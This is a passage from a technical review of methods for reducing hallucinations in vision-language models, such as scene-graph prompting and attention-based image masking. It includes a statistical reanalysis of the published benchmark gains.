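The scene graph method improved on direct answers for all four models in every benchmark in the main comparison. One benchmark, WHOOPS!, has questions about images that defy common sense, so it is relevant to errors in which a model relies on memory over the image. On WHOOPS!, LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 47.3% with direct answers, 61.2% with the scene graph and 46.6% with step-by-step thinking. For Sphinx, though, step-by-step thinking did almost as well as the scene graph, at 60.4% against 61.9%.

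Mitra and colleagues also varied the format of the description, using LLaVA-1.5 13B on the same seven SEED-Bench categories:

| Description | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 69.9 |
| Ordinary caption | 70.7 |
| Scene graph with the coordinates of each object | 70.5 |
| Scene graph | 72.1 |

An ordinary caption gave only about a third of the improvement, and asking for coordinates removed most of the improvement. The differences are small, but they suggest the format matters. CGR's description is in between, since it has fixed headings but no strict format. It must also include the precise positions of text, which a model may not be able to give reliably.

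It's unclear how well scene graphs work for smaller models, which matters because Liu, Liang and colleagues tested CGR on a 7B model. Mitra and colleagues' results for the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 seem inconsistent. The average barely changes, from 66.3% without a graph to 66.1% with one, but in the same table the score rises by at least nine points in each of the seven categories. The average without a graph is also higher than the score in any single category, which is impossible if it is an average of those scores.

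### Visual description grounding

In Ghosh and colleagues' method, the model describes the image, and the description goes before the question. The image stays in the input. These steps are almost the same as in CGR, but the method then uses the description again to rescore the words of the answer.

At each step of the answer, the method discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. It then measures how far each remaining candidate *w* is from what the model predicted at each position *j* in the description. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. Because one of the distributions here puts all its weight on a single token, the formula becomes very simple:

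$$\text{KL}_j(w) = -\log p(w \mid x_{<j})$$

Here $x_{<j}$ is the text before position *j*. The method takes the smallest divergence over all positions and uses its negative as the candidate's new score. Converting the scores into probabilities in the usual way, with exponentials, then gives:

$$P_{\text{new}}(w) \propto \max_j \, p(w \mid x_{<j})$$

The model's original probabilities determine only which candidates pass the cutoff. Each remaining candidate's new probability depends on the highest probability it had anywhere in the description. Suppose the model is about to name the small animal on the blanket and gives "puppy" 0.50, "cat" 0.40 and "sofa" 0.01. The cutoff removes "sofa". If "cat" peaked at 0.90 in the description and "puppy" peaked at 0.10, their new probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, even though the model originally preferred "puppy".

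Ghosh and colleagues describe the rescoring as a comparison with the description, but their formula covers every position in the prompt, including the question. If the formula is taken literally, a misleading question about "pups" could raise the score of its own false premise. The rescoring also seems better suited to open answers than to multiple choice, since an option letter like "D" has no natural counterpart in a description.

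They tested the method on VaLLu, a set of 1,500 questions with open answers that they collected from existing benchmarks. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for factual correctness. Averaged over six models of about 7B parameters, the scores were:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.38 |
| Description added, no rescoring | 2.56 |
| Description and rescoring | 2.86 |
| Description and rescoring, image removed | 2.13 |
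| Description by GPT-4, with rescoring | 3.11 |

The version without rescoring is the closest to CGR, and it produced less than half of the full method's improvement. Its descriptions were probably also better than CGR's would be. In the full method, the model writes its description using visual contrastive decoding, which compares the model's predictions for the original image with those for a distorted copy and favours words that depend on the original. Without this technique, the full method's average fell from 2.86 to 2.71.

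When Ghosh and colleagues removed the image and left the models with only their own descriptions, all six did worse than they had with the image and no description. The descriptions therefore omit or misstate details needed for the answers. This supports CGR's choice to show the image again in the second call, and is evidence against the idea that a description works simply by replacing the image with text.

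Better descriptions from GPT-4 raised the scores further. The same version of GPT-4 wrote these descriptions and graded the answers, so the scores may be biased towards answers that agreed with its descriptions. Descriptions from a small captioning model led to an average score of 2.68, lower than with the models' own descriptions but higher than with direct answers.

### Guidance from a captioning model

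Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can't correct its mistakes by describing the image if it fails to detect the relevant details. They therefore trained a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to write short numbered statements that help answer a particular question. For a question about how many colours an umbrella has, this captioning model writes that the umbrella is purple, yellow, green and orange. With that description, the answering model writes "four" instead of "several".

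The answering model doesn't read the image and the statements together. It calculates two sets of scores for its next word, one from the image and the question and the other from the statements and the question. The method then mixes them:

$$s(w) = (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{image}}(w) + \alpha\, s_{\text{statements}}(w)$$

The weight α depends on how well the statements match the image according to FG-CLIP, a model that scores the fit between images and text. Suppose the scores for "five" and "four" are 2.0 and 1.5 from the image, and 0 and 3.0 from the statements. If α is 0.4, the combined scores are 1.2 for "five" and 2.1 for "four", so "four" is preferred. If the statements match the image poorly and α is only 0.1, the combined scores are 1.8 and 1.65, so "five" is preferred. The method also limits the choice to words that are reasonably likely given the image.

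CGR has no equivalent weight, and its second call includes the description even when the description doesn't fit the image. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues inserted false statements, performance stayed stable with the weight and dropped considerably without it. But the weight, α, is based on an average over all the statements, so one false statement among many true ones would hardly change it.

The main results include MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP, the kind of model FG-CLIP builds on, has trouble telling apart. Accuracy rose from 30.6% to 37.2% for LLaVA-1.5 13B, from 40.6% to 47.5% for LLaVA-NeXT 34B, and from 48.0% to 55.9% for InternVL 26B. The team then gave InternVL statements from different captioning models:

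| Captioning model | InternVL's accuracy on MMVP (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, no extra training | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, no extra training | 52.6 |
| OpenAI o3, no extra training | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained for the task | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained for the task | 55.9 |

InternVL did worse with statements from the untrained 3B model than with no statements. Training the 3B model turned that loss of about three points into a gain of about three. The results Chen, Zhang and colleagues report for the untrained 7B model are identical on all six measures to InternVL's results without statements. This may be a copying error, so it's hard to know how much training improved the 7B model.

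The training rewarded the captioning model when GPT-4 could answer the question correctly from the statements alone. It also rewarded covering the key facts, matching the image and keeping to the format. CGR's description has to serve any question, and it comes from the same model that has trouble answering. Some of the improvement in these experiments probably comes from a second model detecting details that the first one missed, which CGR can't provide.

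## How are irrelevant parts of an image found and masked?

VAR calls the model twice. The first call produces an attention map for the question. VAR then changes the image so that patches that received little attention should have less influence, and the second call uses the same question with the changed image.

A soft mask dims or tints a region, while a hard mask removes it. Liu, Liang and colleagues write in their main text of "masking unimportant regions", which suggests a hard mask, but the algorithm in their supplement applies a very weak soft mask.

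### VAR's published algorithm

The algorithm in the supplement has four steps:

1. Take the attention map *M* from the question to the visual tokens in the model's final layer.
2. Compute 1 − *M*, so that patches with little attention get the highest values.
3. Normalise and filter the result to get *F*.
4. Blend *F* with the original image *I*:

$$I' = 0.85\,I + 0.15\,F$$

Pixel values usually run from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If *F* uses the same scale, it is 0 where attention is highest and 255 where attention is lowest. A pixel of 200 then becomes 0.85 × 200 = 170 in the most relevant area, and 170 + 0.15 × 255, or about 208, in the least relevant one.

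| Original pixel | Where attention is highest | Where attention is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | 38 |
| 200 | 170 | 208 |
| 255 (white) | 217 | 255 |

VAR therefore darkens the relevant areas slightly and puts a pale tint over the rest. The contrast of black print on white paper falls from 255 to 217 everywhere in the image, so a distracting sign in a "masked" area is still as easy to read as the evidence. The model's only cue is a brightness difference of at most 38 levels, and it isn't obvious why a model should treat the darker area as the important one.

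Liu, Liang and colleagues don't specify the scale of *F*. If *F* ran from 0 to 1 while the pixels ran from 0 to 255, the tint would add at most 0.15 to any pixel, and VAR would just darken the whole image by 15%.

They don't specify the filter or the kind of normalisation either. Suppose a stray background patch has an attention weight of 0.1, the evidence has 0.004 and an ordinary background patch has 0.0005. Inverting these weights gives 0.9, 0.996 and 0.9995. Stretching them to a scale from 0 to 255 gives 0, 246 and 255. The evidence gets nearly the same tint as the ordinary background, and only the stray patch stands out. A suitable filter could prevent this, but anyone reproducing VAR has to guess which one the team used.

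The difference between the main text and the supplement has led to two versions of VAR. When Liu, Chen and colleagues tested it, they built a binary mask from the final layer's attention and added their own clean-up steps. Their scores therefore don't measure how well the published blend works.

### Darkening the image instead of tinting it

Multiplying the pixels by a map has a stronger effect than blending the map in. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models*, use the simplest form:

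$$I' = \Phi \cdot I$$

Φ is a heatmap with a value for every pixel, high in relevant areas and low elsewhere. Multiplying the image by Φ lowers both brightness and contrast in irrelevant areas, which makes text there harder to read.

Liu, Chen and colleagues set a lower limit on the darkening in their own method, Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA). They designed it in response to their finding that models often attend to the right place and still answer wrongly:

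$$I' = (\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,e) \cdot I$$

The map *e* is close to 1 for evidence and close to 0 elsewhere. With α at 0.5, the setting they used, no pixel loses more than half its brightness.

| Method | Pixel of 200, most relevant area | Pixel of 200, least relevant area | Contrast of black print on white, least relevant area |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 170 | 208 | 217 |
| Attention Prompting | 200 | 0 | 0 |
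| VEA | 200 | 100 | 128 |

(The row for Attention Prompting assumes the heatmap covers the full range from 0 to 1.) Unlike VAR, both of these methods can leave the evidence unchanged.

Yu and colleagues get their heatmap from either LLaVA or CLIP. With LLaVA, they let the model answer the question once and average the attention from the answer's tokens to each patch in a single layer. With CLIP, they calculate how much each patch contributes to the score for the match between image and question. This finds objects that the question mentions, but an answer may also depend on objects it doesn't mention. They therefore make a second map that marks every patch except blank background, and combine the two values for each patch:

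$$\Psi = a + b - ab$$

A patch with 0.2 in one map and 0.8 in the other gets 0.84, so a high value in either map is enough to keep it bright.

Because the method changes only the image, it works with models whose attention weights aren't public. Yu and colleagues used it on GPT-4V and Gemini as well as on open models. They also ran two tests of hallucination, one on a subset of POPE and one on unanswerable questions from VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people:

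| Heatmap | POPE subset (%) | Unanswerable VizWiz questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.00 | 81.41 |
| From CLIP | 82.81 | 83.83 |
| From LLaVA | 83.52 | 85.26 |

The best gains are 2.52 points on POPE and 3.85 on VizWiz. The VizWiz gain is in the share of unanswerable questions that the model recognised as unanswerable. A darkened image might make a model more likely to reply that it can't answer, which would raise this share even if the model used the image no better. On VizWiz as a whole, LLaVA's accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. If both figures come from LLaVA and the same set of questions, its accuracy on the answerable questions rose by less than 0.4 points or fell.

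The map also needs to suit the question. SoM, an older method, marks up the objects in an image with outlines and labels regardless of the question. It cut LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, from 48.3% to 18.8%, while Attention Prompting raised it to 48.8%. (SoM's labels may also have covered up some of the text.)

### Choosing layers and cleaning the map

VAR takes its map from the final layer, by which point most of the visual information has moved into the words of the question. Liu, Chen and colleagues instead computed every layer's AUROC on 100 TextVQA examples with marked evidence regions and kept the best 10% of layers. These were layers 14, 15, 17 and 19 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 7B, and layers 18, 22 and 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The final layer wasn't among the best in any of the six models they list. The test has to be run only once per model,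 but it requires labelled images.

Yu and colleagues also compared layers and got the best results from layer 20 of LLaVA-13B. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, accuracy was 36.95% with layer 20, 36.15% with layer 23 and 35.15% with no heatmap. They describe layers 22 and 23 as the last two, but LLaVA-13B has 40 layers, so these results don't show how well the final layer works.

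To make a map for a new question, VEA runs the model as far as the first token of its answer and averages the attention in the chosen layers. It then treats a patch as stray if it scores more than ten times as high as the highest of its eight neighbours, and replaces its score with their average. The weight of the stray patch in the VAR example would drop from 0.1 to about 0.0005 if its neighbours were ordinary background. Two stray patches side by side would keep their high scores, though, since each would have a high-scoring neighbour.

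Next, VEA blurs the map so that the darkened image doesn't look like a mosaic of squares. Removing each step in turn gave these results:

| Version of VEA | Exact match (%) | Token F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.4 | 68.1 |
| Without removing stray patches | 70.9 | 64.9 |
| Without selecting layers | 71.0 | 65.3 |
| Without blurring | 68.3 | 62.8 |

Blurring the map mattered about twice as much as selecting the layers, which is surprising because blurring makes the map less precise. Sharp edges between patches probably interfere with how the model processes the image. Yu and colleagues similarly concluded that blocky heatmaps could make answers worse, so they smoothed theirs with an averaging filter.

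Liu, Chen and colleagues describe the amount of blurring in two conflicting ways. In one passage, the standard deviation of the blur is half the image's shorter side. For a 336 by 336 pixel image, that is 168 pixels. A single bright patch in the centre would then still have about 60% of its peak value at the middle of each edge, so the mask would be almost flat. In another passage, the whole blurring window is half the shorter side wide, which would keep the bright area much more compact.

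Their description of α also contradicts their formula. They write that a larger α makes the background darker, but in the formula a larger α makes it lighter, and α = 1 leaves the image unchanged. This doesn't affect their main results, which use α = 0.5, where α and 1 − α are equal.

VEA changes the prompt as well as the image, adding an instruction to use only words from the picture, "especially those in the highlighted region". VEA raised exact match by an average of 5.7 points over eight models, but some of that gain may come from the instruction, since none of the tests above removes it.

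Yu and colleagues had found that LLaVA did worse on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, when a similar instruction told it that the answer lay in the highlighted area. It did better when they first asked it to judge whether the highlighted area supported the answer, and used the original image if it didn't. VEA has no such check, but it was tested mostly on documents and signs, where the answer is usually a piece of text in one place. The instruction may suit those questions better.

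VEA doesn't always use the answering model's own attention either. Extracting attention weights from LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 took too much memory, so Liu, Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to make their attention maps. An improvement in these two models could therefore come from Qwen's ability to find the evidence, and doesn't show that they had attended to it themselves.

The same applies to their test with damaged images, which used LLaVA-NeXT-7B on TextVQA. VEA improved exact match by 16.4 points when they added heavy noise and by 25.8 points when they hid 30% of the patches at random. Darkening can't restore a hidden patch, so the 25.8-point gain must come from better use of the visible patches or from the change in the prompt.

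### Blacking out regions but keeping the original image

A hard mask can remove evidence along with irrelevant regions. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, An, Tian and colleagues (2024) reduce this risk with Assembly of Global and Local Attention (AGLA), a method that has the model answer from both a masked image and the original.

An and colleagues found that a few patches dominated the answering model's attention whatever object the question asked about, even when the object was absent. They therefore take their map from BLIP-ITM, a separate model that judges whether an image and a text match. Their technique, GradCAM, multiplies each attention weight by how much the match score would rise if that weight rose slightly:

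$$\text{score}(j) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h} \sum_{i} \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial\, \text{match}}{\partial C^{(h)}_{ij}}\right) C^{(h)}_{ij}$$

Here *C* is the attention from word *i* to patch *j* in head *h*, and *H* is the number of heads. If one patch has an attention weight of 0.4 and a derivative of 0.1, its score is 0.04. Another patch with a weight of 0.1 and a derivative of 0.9 has a score of 0.09. The second patch is rated as more relevant despite receiving less attention, because it contributes more to the match between the image and the question.

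AGLA then blacks out the lowest-scoring pixels. The share it removes is half the match score, so a score of 0.8 removes 40% of the image and a score of 0.1 removes 5%. This is a sensible precaution for questions about absent objects, because they should match the image poorly, and AGLA would then leave most of the scene for the model to check.

The answering model processes both images and adds up its scores for each possible next token *w*:

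$$s(w) = s_{\text{original}}(w) + \alpha\, s_{\text{masked}}(w)$$

In most of the tests α is 2, so the masked image counts twice as much as the original. Suppose the question is whether there is a bench. The original image gives "Yes" a score of 2.0 and "No" a score of 1.5, and the masked image gives them 0.5 and 1.5. The totals are then 3.0 and 4.5, so the answer changes from "Yes" to "No".

AGLA also discards any token whose probability given the original image is less than half that of the top token. On a yes/no question, it therefore can't overturn an answer that the model gives a probability of more than about two thirds, even if that answer is a hallucination.

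On the adversarial version of POPE, averaged over three image collections, AGLA raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 7B from 76.0% to 81.1% and that of InstructBLIP 7B from 72.4% to 77.3%. It also reduced the share of LLaVA's captions containing a hallucinated object from 51% to 43%, and CHAIR_i from 15.2% to 14.1%. The captions mentioned 78.9% of the objects actually present, up from 75.2%, so the improvement didn't come from leaving out real objects.

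The results on ROPE, which asks about several objects at once, vary much more. When all the objects were of the same type, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 18.5% to 60.5%, but the smaller MiniCPM-V's rose only from 18.3% to 25.4%.

These comparisons overstate the method's benefit, because the baseline picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. Adding the two sets of scores makes the top token more probable even if the masked image adds no new information. If both images gave identical scores, an α of 2 would triple them, and a 60% chance of the right answer would become 77%.

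An and colleagues tested other ways of picking the next token, using LLaVA-1.5 on the adversarial questions for MSCOCO images:

| How the model picks a token | Without AGLA (%) | With AGLA (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 78.96 | 83.87 | 4.91 |
| At random, with sharpened probabilities | 81.77 | 84.33 | 2.56 |
| Always the most probable | 83.63 | 85.00 | 1.37 |

Always taking the most probable token gives nearly the same accuracy as AGLA with random picking, and needs no mask at all. The gain of 1.37 points is a better guide to what masking adds. (At least in that last test, the masked image had a weight of only 1.)

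Another set of tests, on the version of POPE that asks about common objects, varied the mask itself:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original image only | 81.88 |
| Masked image only | 83.53 |
| Both images, random pixels masked | 83.56 |
| Both images, encoder's output masked | 85.27 |
| Both images, soft mask | 85.51 |
| Both images, hard mask (AGLA) | 86.12 |

Masking random pixels produced about 40% of the full gain, so that part can't come from finding the right region. Much of it probably comes from the sharpening of the probabilities. The other 60% depends on where the mask goes.

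The hard mask beat the soft one by only 0.6 points. Masking the encoder's output did slightly worse than either. An and colleagues attribute this to leakage, because the encoder has already mixed information across patches. This is a reason to alter the pixels instead, as all the methods here do.

### Removing attention that has nothing to do with the question

If some patches attract attention whatever the question is, another solution is to measure that attention and divide it out. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing by Contrastive Attention*, do this with a method called CARVE. They run the model once with the actual question and once with a general instruction, and compare the two attention maps:

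$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{A_i^{\text{question}}}{A_i^{\text{general}} + \lambda}$$

The small constant λ keeps the ratio from becoming very large where the general attention is close to zero. Suppose λ is 0.01. A colourful poster gets 0.10 of the attention with the question and 0.20 with the general instruction, while a small sign gets 0.06 and 0.02. The poster's ratio is 0.10/0.21, or about 0.5, and the sign's is 0.06/0.03, or 2. The sign ranks higher even though it received less attention than the poster in both maps.

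Ge and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the attention a patch gets is the product of how eye-catching it is and how relevant it is, and that all patches are equally relevant under a general instruction. These assumptions may fail when the evidence is also the most prominent thing in the image. Suppose a question is about a dog, and the dog gets 0.10 in both maps, while the blanket under it gets 0.02 with the question and 0.01 with the general instruction. The dog's ratio is 0.91 and the blanket's is 1, so CARVE would rank the blanket higher.

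The motivation for masking was that cluttered images seem to scatter a model's attention. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's attention was more scattered on images with more edges and more varied colours, and its accuracy fell from about 76% to 65% between the most concentrated attention maps and the most scattered. This is only a correlation, and cluttered images may be harder for other reasons. In two examples, though, the background was masked by hand, and the relevant part was then cropped and enlarged. The model came to favour the right answer over the wrong one after about 2% of one image and 65% of the other had been masked.

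CARVE automates these steps. It combines the contrasted maps from several layers, keeps the highest-scoring pixels, groups them into connected regions and retains the best two or three. It then masks everything else, crops the image to what is left and enlarges it. The model answers from this new image alone. Accuracy rose on every benchmark in the main comparison, including V*, which asks about small details in large photographs:

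| Model | POPE (%) | V* (%) | TextVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 83.6 → 89.0 | 38.7 → 66.5 | 47.8 → 58.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 84.6 → 90.7 | 42.4 → 74.3 | 57.1 → 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.0 → 89.7 | 50.8 → 59.7 | 75.0 → 81.9 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 75% is relative, based on a rise from 42.4% to 74.3%, or about 32 percentage points.

Much of this gain probably comes from the enlargement. At LLaVA-1.5's input size, a small detail may fill less than one patch. After cropping, it covers many patches, so the encoder can capture things it had lost. VAR, VEA and AGLA leave everything at its original size, so they can't recover such details this way. On TextVQA, a method that crops without masking raised LLaVA-1.5 7B from 47.8% to 56.1%, about four fifths of CARVE's gain.

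The choice of layers mattered here too. On TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 49.2% with maps from layers 10 to 15, 56.4% with layers 15 to 20 and 58.2% with layers 20 to 25. VEA selected somewhat earlier layers for the same model, between 14 and 19. Its layers had to match marked evidence, whereas CARVE's had to produce right answers after the division and the crop.

CARVE did best when it kept between 20% and 60% of the pixels in two or three regions. Keeping only 20% in a single region removed needed information and reduced accuracy. CARVE also increased the average time per question from 0.17 to 1.34 seconds, because the model has to process the image three times.

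### The designs side by side

The extra passes in this table are in addition to the one that produces the answer.

| Method | Source of the map | Change to the image | Original also used for the answer? | Extra passes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | Final layer of the answering model | Pale tint over areas with little attention | No | One |
| Attention Prompting | CLIP, or one layer of LLaVA | Darkens low-scoring areas | No | One by CLIP, or a full answer by LLaVA |
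| VEA | Best 10% of layers, in the answering model or a substitute | Darkens low-scoring areas by up to half | No | One, as far as the first token |
| AGLA | GradCAM on BLIP-ITM | Blacks out up to half of a copy | Yes | One by BLIP-ITM, and a second run of the answering model |
| CARVE | Attention under the question divided by attention under a general instruction | Masks, crops and enlarges | No | Two |

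## How much did the two methods help when tested?

Three teams have tested both CGR and VAR, with different results. On MMVU, the two methods made almost no difference. On questions that ask a model to read text in an image, CGR gained about 3.6 points and VAR about 2.2. On long texts converted into images, both usually made the answers worse. The teams also built the methods in different ways, which probably explains some of the difference.

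### The original test on MMVU

Liu, Liang and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.6 7B on all 893 question pairs with each method separately and with both together. They also tried the "Instruction" prompt, asking the model to extract information without writing it down.

| Version | RA (%) | MR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 47.14 | 34.22 |
| Instruction prompt | 43.34 | 40.09 |
| CGR | 47.93 | 33.23 |
| VAR | 47.59 | 32.97 |
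| CGR and VAR | 47.48 | 32.91 |

CGR raised robustness accuracy by 0.79 points, VAR by 0.45 and the combination by 0.34. (The paper prints the last figure as 0.36. It also gives the Instruction prompt's rise in MR as 6.68 points, when the scores imply 5.87.)

Two decimal places make these differences look more solid than they are, so it helps to convert them into pairs. An RA of 47.93% is 428 pairs out of 893. The misleading rate then gives the number of pairs in which the model answered the positive question correctly:

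$$\text{positive right} = \frac{\text{both right}}{1 - \text{MR}} = \frac{428}{1 - 0.3323} = 641$$

The model therefore got the positive question right and the negative one wrong in 641 − 428 = 213 pairs. The same calculation for every version gives:

| Version | Both right | Positive right | Positive right, negative wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 421 | 640 | 219 |
| Instruction prompt | 387 | 646 | 259 |
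| CGR | 428 | 641 | 213 |
| VAR | 425 | 634 | 209 |
| CGR and VAR | 424 | 632 | 208 |

CGR gained seven pairs, VAR four and the combination three. The methods were meant to fix the 219 pairs in which the model could answer the plain question but not the misleading one paired with it. With CGR, 213 such pairs remained. LLaVA-OneVision 7B, another model of about the same size, got 541 pairs right with no remedy, 120 more than LLaVA-1.6.

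VAR's misleading rate can improve when the model gets worse at reading the image, because a pair no longer counts towards the rate if the model fails the positive question. VAR reduced the number of misled pairs by ten, but only four more pairs became fully right. The other six are a net loss on the positive questions.

This pattern is stronger when the two methods are combined. The combination has the lowest MR in the table, but choosing it for that reason would be a mistake, because it got fewer pairs fully right than either method alone and answered eight fewer positive questions correctly than the model with no remedy.

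CGR doesn't have this problem, since it gained one positive question and lost none overall. The Instruction prompt gained six but also added 40 misled pairs. Its whole loss came from the negative questions, even though it included a sample answer that corrected a false premise.

### Could seven pairs be chance?

The 893 pairs are a sample of all the pairs that the team could have written. With a different sample, the scores would have been somewhat different. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation:

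$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4714 \times (1 - 0.4714)}{893}} = 0.0167$$

This is 1.67 percentage points, or about 15 pairs. A 95% interval around the baseline is roughly 43.9% to 50.4%, and every version except the Instruction prompt falls well inside it.

That interval is too wide for comparing the two methods, though, because both were tested on the same questions, and a hard pair is likely to be hard with or without CGR. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends analyzing the difference in scores on each question, which usually gives a smaller standard error without extra testing.

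For answers that are simply right or wrong, the usual method is McNemar's test. It uses only the pairs whose result changed. If *b* is the number of pairs a method gained and *c* the number it lost, the test statistic, as in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), is:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

A value above 3.84 means that a result this lopsided would occur less than 5% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

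For CGR, *b* − *c* is 7. If it gained eight pairs and lost one, the statistic is 36/9 = 4.0, just over the threshold. If it gained 107 and lost 100, the statistic is 36/207 = 0.17, and the improvement looks like noise. Robustness accuracy is 47.93% in both cases, so telling them apart requires item-level results that show which pairs each version got right, but the published table has only totals.

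Converting the scores for MMVU's 12 categories into pairs shows that CGR gained at least eight pairs and lost at least one, while VAR gained at least 21 and lost at least 17, with its losses concentrated in categories such as shape and relationships. These are minimums, because a gain and a loss in the same category cancel out in its score.

With so few changes, it is better to use the exact version of the test, which treats each changed pair as a coin flip. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses this version. Here *p* is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the method makes no difference:

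| Method | Gained | Lost | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGR, fewest possible changes | 8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| CGR, one more change each way | 9 | 2 | 0.07 |
| VAR, fewest possible changes | 21 | 17 | 0.63 |

CGR's gain is statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level only if the description changed the result of exactly nine of the 893 pairs. That seems unlikely, because CGR adds a whole description to the input. One extra gain and one extra loss in the same category would cancel out in that category's total, but would raise the p-value above 0.05.

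Even the best case is doubtful, because the team compared four versions with the baseline, and each added version makes it more likely that one looks good by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, argues that such comparisons need a correction for this as well as question-by-question pairing. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0125 here, and CGR's p-value is above that under any assumption.

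VAR's gain is at most 0.65 standard errors, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes even a full standard error as very weak evidence.

CGR may still produce a real improvement of 0.8 points, but MMVU is too small to detect it reliably. If the description changed the result of 5% of pairs, a benchmark would need about 3,100 pairs to have an even chance of detecting a gain of that size.

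The evidence that the Instruction prompt did harm is much stronger than the evidence that either remedy helped. The prompt caused a net loss of 34 pairs, which is statistically significant at the 0.05 level unless the prompt changed the results of more than about 280 pairs.

Item-level counts are easy to publish, and *Magnifying What Matters* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports them for a test that enlarged the relevant words on a page of text and asked a model the same 1,000 questions again. The model corrected 219 wrong answers and changed 55 right answers to wrong ones. These counts give a McNemar's statistic of 97, which practically rules out chance.

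Liu, Liang and colleagues conclude that their dataset and strategies "significantly improve" robustness. They report no statistical test for the two strategies, so "significantly" can only mean "considerably" here. That may fairly describe the effect of the dataset, since training on it produced larger gains, but it is hard to apply to the strategies' gains of seven or four pairs.

### Why the gains did not add up

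If the two methods had worked independently, the combination might have gained about 11 pairs, for a total of 432. It reached 424.

Liu, Liang and colleagues suggest that the two methods conflict. In their view, CGR extracts information and so helps with positive questions, while VAR draws attention to critical visual features. Using both may shift the model's focus and undo the improvement in understanding the questions.

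The combination had hardly any such improvement to lose, since CGR alone answered only one more of the 893 positive questions correctly and VAR alone answered six fewer. The combination answered eight fewer, which is roughly what VAR's result alone would predict. The shortfall of eight fully correct pairs is also small enough to be chance. No experiment in the paper tests whether the model's focus shifted.

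The combination behaved almost exactly like VAR. Their scores were identical in seven of the 12 categories and differed by at most three pairs in each of the others. Adding CGR gained seven pairs with the original image but lost one with VAR. This could be because a description written from an altered image repeats whatever the model misread there, but it could equally be noise. The combination takes more computation than CGR alone and gets fewer pairs right.

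### The retest on reading tasks

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested CGR and VAR in 2025 on eight models from the LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 families. They compared the two methods with AGLA, with their own method VEA, and with a plain instruction to focus on the most relevant visual evidence. The questions came from four existing tasks: text in photographs (TextVQA), documents (DocVQA), receipts (SROIE) and infographics (InfographicVQA).

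These are the average gains over the eight models and four tasks:

| Version | Gain in exact match (points) | Gain in token F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| VAR | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| CGR | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| AGLA | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| VEA | 5.7 | 6.8 |

CGR and VAR each raised exact match in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and task. The plain instruction barely improved exact match, so telling a model to look carefully doesn't seem to be enough.

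The gains varied between tasks:

| Task | Exact match with no remedy (%) | Gain with CGR (points) | Gain with VAR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in photographs | 77.3 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Infographics | 46.5 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Receipts | 64.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Documents | 68.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Much of CGR's lead on photographs comes from LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which improved from 48.4% to 66.5%. The other seven models gained 3.7 points on average.

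CGR gained 7.0 points with LLaVA-NeXT across the four reading tasks, about nine times the gain on MMVU. The MMVU test used the same model series under the name LLaVA-1.6, but the 7B versions in the two tests contain different language models. The contrast is large, even though the scores measure different things.

The tasks themselves may explain much of it. In a reading task, the answer is usually text in the image, so once the model has copied that text into its description, it only has to pick out the right part. On MMVU, the model also has to reject a false premise, and a correct description doesn't guarantee that it will. Even in MMVU's category for text and numbers, CGR gained only one pair out of 82.

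The retest also replaced the prompt's six headings with a short request to describe the relevant details, "especially any visible text or objects", which suits reading tasks very well. Otherwise the retest was close to the original CGR, since the model wrote the description without seeing the question and still had the image when it answered.

The team changed VAR more, replacing the published algorithm's pale tint with a binary mask. For the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, it used attention maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as it did for VEA. The borrowed maps don't seem to have affected VAR's average gain much, which was 2.1 points in exact match on those four models and 2.4 on the four that could supply their own maps.

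### Problems with the retest's scores

Some of the exact match scores can't fit the paper's own definition. Any answer that counts as an exact match also gets full marks on token F1, so average exact match can't be higher than average token F1. But on TextVQA, exact match is higher for all eight models when no remedy is applied. Gemma 3 27B, for example, scores 85.2% on exact match and 57.6% on token F1.

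The team probably counted an answer as an exact match if it contained the right words. A long answer could then count as a match but score lower on token F1 because of its extra words. A method that shortens the answers will therefore raise token F1 even if no more of them are right.

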